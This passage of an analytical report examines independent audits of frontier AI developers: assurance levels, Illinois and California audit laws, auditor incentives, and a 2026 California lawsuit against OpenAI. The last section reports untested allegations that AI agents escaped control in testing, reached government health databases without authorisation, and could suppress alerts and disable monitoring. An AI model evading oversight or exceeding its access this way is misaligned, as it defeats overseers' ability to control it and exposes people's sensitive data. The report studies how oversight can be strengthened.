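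The verbal descriptions are also hard to convert into numbers. An AAL-3 audit is supposed to show that its conclusion is "highly likely to be true". If that means 95%, and an honest auditor endorses 95% of true claims, then a reader who already thinks the claim is 80% likely needs an auditor who catches 80% of false claims. A reader who starts at 50% needs one who catches 95%, so no level of access can guarantee both readers the same confidence.

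The assumptions about deception are more useful because they set an upper limit on the detection rate. If a fifth of false claims involve deliberate concealment and an AAL-2 auditor can't detect any of those claims, its detection rate can't exceed 0.8.

The levels also combine access with independence. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosing conflicts of interest, AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and a spread of clients, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. Ideally, each higher level would improve detection and reduce the suppression of findings. But it would be safer to grade access and independence separately, because a developer may find it easier to grant deep access than to give up choosing and paying the auditor.

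The scale is still useful, since a reader who sees "AAL-1" at least learns that the auditor accepted most of the company's statements without checking them. It would be more useful if someone ran the planted-fault tests suggested earlier and published the results by level.

### Checking a company against its own rules

An auditor can also check whether a company follows its own safety policy, without assessing whether its model is safe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines this kind of audit. A company has to decide who does the review, what the reviewer may see, how the reviewer judges compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect decisions about the model, and when the review takes place. For each choice, the paper suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options.

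A compliance review is easier than an audit of overall risk because the reviewer can check the company's conduct against a written standard, such as whether it ran a promised test before release. But a company can fully comply with a weak policy. TÜV Rheinland's certificate for the breast implant maker PIP had a similar weakness because it covered paperwork more than the implants.

There is some agreement on what audits should cover. Brundage and colleagues say the risks they want audited largely match those in company policies, recent regulation and emerging standards from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The harder disputes are about access, payment and publication.

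### Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin in 2028.

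California took a different approach and regulated the auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry and, from 2029, bans anyone outside it from auditing the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A companion law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to designate expert auditors called independent verification organisations. Nobody has to hire one, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored SB 813, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

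| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The company, from the registry | The company, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The company may pay a reasonable fee | The company may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
| What access does the law guarantee? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | None | None |
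| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's details and procedures, but not its reports | The agency's criteria for auditors, but not audit reports |
| What does a false or careless report cost the auditor? | Nothing under this law | Possible removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Possible loss of designation |

Illinois has the strongest rule on access. A developer can't lawfully withhold material that auditors need, though it can make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Private contracts seldom guarantee that much access. Transluce, for instance, gets only what OpenAI agrees to provide.

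The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls. Among other things, the Act requires developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds itself. It also penalises developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. A clean report in 2028 will therefore be evidence that a developer follows its framework, but readers will have to judge for themselves whether the framework is adequate.

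The developer has 30 days to publish the report and may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. But the auditor has no right to comment, and the developer may bind it to confidentiality. Readers then can't tell a harmless redaction from one that weakens the auditor's conclusion. The auditor can partly address this by stating in the report which passages its conclusion depends on.

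State officials may see no more than the public does. The Act gives the attorney general and the emergency management agency a redacted copy, but no explicit right to an unredacted one. The legislature evidently expected them to obtain some unredacted copies, because another clause exempts any they possess from freedom-of-information requests.

A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For any company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost about the same amount. A developer that cared only about money might skip the first audit, although a public lawsuit from the attorney general would probably hurt it more than the fine.

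A developer could also drop an auditor before the report is finished and hire another. The Act doesn't require developers to announce an audit when it starts, so the public might never know.

### What California asks of auditors

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on independence. Auditors can't check their own work, so a firm like Goodfire couldn't audit the training runs it had helped to fix. Their staff can't discuss jobs with the company during the audit, and people who left the company within the past year can't audit what they used to be responsible for. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards. The final law doesn't, so an auditor can join right after the audit if they didn't discuss the job with the company during it.

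Each report has to describe the audit's limitations, including any part of the agreed scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. An audience needs almost exactly this information to estimate a detection rate. Unfortunately, the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, which already knows about the gaps.

The law may also be narrower than its title suggests. It covers audits of controls that state law requires, so it may not cover tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

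SB 813's legal protection for developers weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for damages.

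Dropping the immunity from lawsuits was probably the most important decision in any of these laws. In the earlier model, an auditor needed a detection rate above 0.6 to deter developers with false claims. If immunity raised the value of an endorsement from 10 to 50, the auditor would need a rate of about 0.89. Immunity would have given developers with false claims a much stronger reason to obtain certificates and to look for a lenient certifier.

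### The European code and the White House Accord

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they search properly and can't find anyone qualified.

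The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to want more evaluators. Developers appoint the evaluators, and the AI Act's fines fall on developers. The code's 20 business days for most evaluations would at least be a large improvement on SecureBio's four.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is weaker. It is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator would risk embarrassment but not a fine. If all of OpenAI's embedded assessments count towards the accord, including Goodfire's help with debugging, then it mainly requires that some outside body be present.

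### Which rules make a false endorsement costly

Under the honesty condition, the chance of exposure (x) times the resulting loss (L) has to exceed the gain from endorsing (G). The Illinois Act reduces G a little by banning payment for favourable results and financial stakes between auditor and developer. But the developer chooses an auditor every year, so an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to report favourably. The Act adds nothing to L. An auditor that signs a false report might still face a fraud claim under other laws, though it would be hard to prove that the auditor knew the report was false.

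AB 1405 increases L, the auditor's loss if it is caught endorsing a false claim, because an auditor removed from the registry can't do this work in California. The difficulty is x, the chance of exposure. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, but hardly anyone outside the company sees the audit. Reports are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects if they come forward. Suppose an auditor would lose 10 if removed, would gain 1 by endorsing a false claim, and has a 5% chance of being exposed. Its expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so it does better to endorse the claim.

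AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own professional rules instead of some of its requirements. Accountants may have more to lose than other auditors, because the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them, and a firm that lost its licence would lose much more than its AI work.

Under SB 813, the grounds for ending an auditor's designation include misrepresentations in audit reports and failure to follow standards. The agency has until 2028 to write the procedures, so it is too early to say how strict they will be.

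The threat of losing certification did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. None of the three American laws includes the main parts of the reform that did work there, such as random assignment or repeat measurements. As written, Illinois's law mostly ensures that an audit report exists, and California's mostly lets the public look up who the auditors are.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. If it also reviewed a sample of unredacted reports and the evidence behind them, it would raise x without making secrets public.

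### Starting with weak rules

The case for weak rules is mainly practical. Few people can audit a frontier developer. If Illinois required AAL-3 in 2028, there might be no qualified auditor, or one firm might get all the work. A modest requirement creates steady demand for audits, which pays for training auditors and gives regulators examples to use in writing better standards. Citizen Portal reports that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told a legislative hearing that AB 1405 was "a good first step". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were building the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

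The laws allow for this. Every year from 2029, the Illinois agency must report on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the Act. California's agency must keep revising its criteria for designated auditors.

At the same hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. She argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would lead to poor audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the objection is reasonable.

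Believing a weak certificate may be worse than distrusting it, because people who correctly distrust it ignore it and lose little. Suppose relying on a false claim does nine times as much harm as relying on a true one does good, so that people should rely on a claim only if it is at least 90% likely to be true. Suppose also that 80 of 100 claims are true.

| Audit | What people believe about it | Claims they rely on | Net benefit |
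| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | None | 0 |
| Weak (d = 0.2) | That it is weak | None | 0 |
| Weak (d = 0.2) | That it is strong | 76 true, 16 false | −68 |
| Strong (d = 0.9) | That it is strong | 76 true, 2 false | +58 |

A weak audit that people mistake for a strong one can be worse than no audit. California requires its agency to state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement by the state. That helps people who read the agency's website, but a developer can still write "audited by a state-registered auditor" in a press release.

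A weak legal minimum can also lead developers to give evaluators less access than they do voluntarily. A developer that now lets evaluators work inside the company could stop doing so and cite its compliance report to show that it has met its obligations. But voluntary access like METR's could instead become the model for later law. The outcome will depend partly on whether customers and insurers ask for more than the law requires.

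Legislators can get much of the benefit of audits with less of the danger if they allow shallower audits but strictly require auditors to disclose the limits of their work. A young auditing firm may be unable to check a company's use of computing power, but any firm can state that it didn't check. If the public report that Illinois requires had to include California's description of limitations and a label such as AAL-1, readers would be much less likely to mistake a weak audit for a strong one.

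### Evidence that comes out in court

A lawsuit can reveal evidence that no auditor saw or was free to publish. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

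Some of the allegations, which no court has tested, concern safety claims directly. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the attorney general, OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during experimental testing while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing, and that its agents gained unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information.

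OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general.

If the figure of 80 incidents is right, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was narrow, because readers can't learn much about the other 79 from an audit of one.

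In an American civil case, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A developer being sued can't choose who investigates it, limit the investigation to one training run, or withdraw a question partway through. A judge can also penalize it for withholding evidence, whereas a developer that refuses an auditor risks only criticism in a report.

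The process is slow, however, and had apparently produced little by November. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint says the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. Much of the evidence that reporters quoted from the complaint came from OpenAI itself. For example, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions the company's October report that agents deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

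Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings, or letting an auditor write them down, is dangerous. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the true extent of its violations, and he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If he wins on those grounds, withholding findings will look dangerous too. A settlement could leave it unclear whether either choice is dangerous, and keep most of the documents sealed.

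Lawsuits affect auditors mainly by raising the chance that a false endorsement is exposed. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their reports and the evidence behind them for ten years, so a court could later compare what an auditor found with what it wrote. In the registry example, the auditor's gain from a false endorsement was 1 and the expected loss was 0.5. An independent 10% chance that a lawsuit would reveal the auditor's files would raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 14.5% and the expected loss to 1.45. The expected loss would then exceed the gain, so the auditor would do better to tell the truth.
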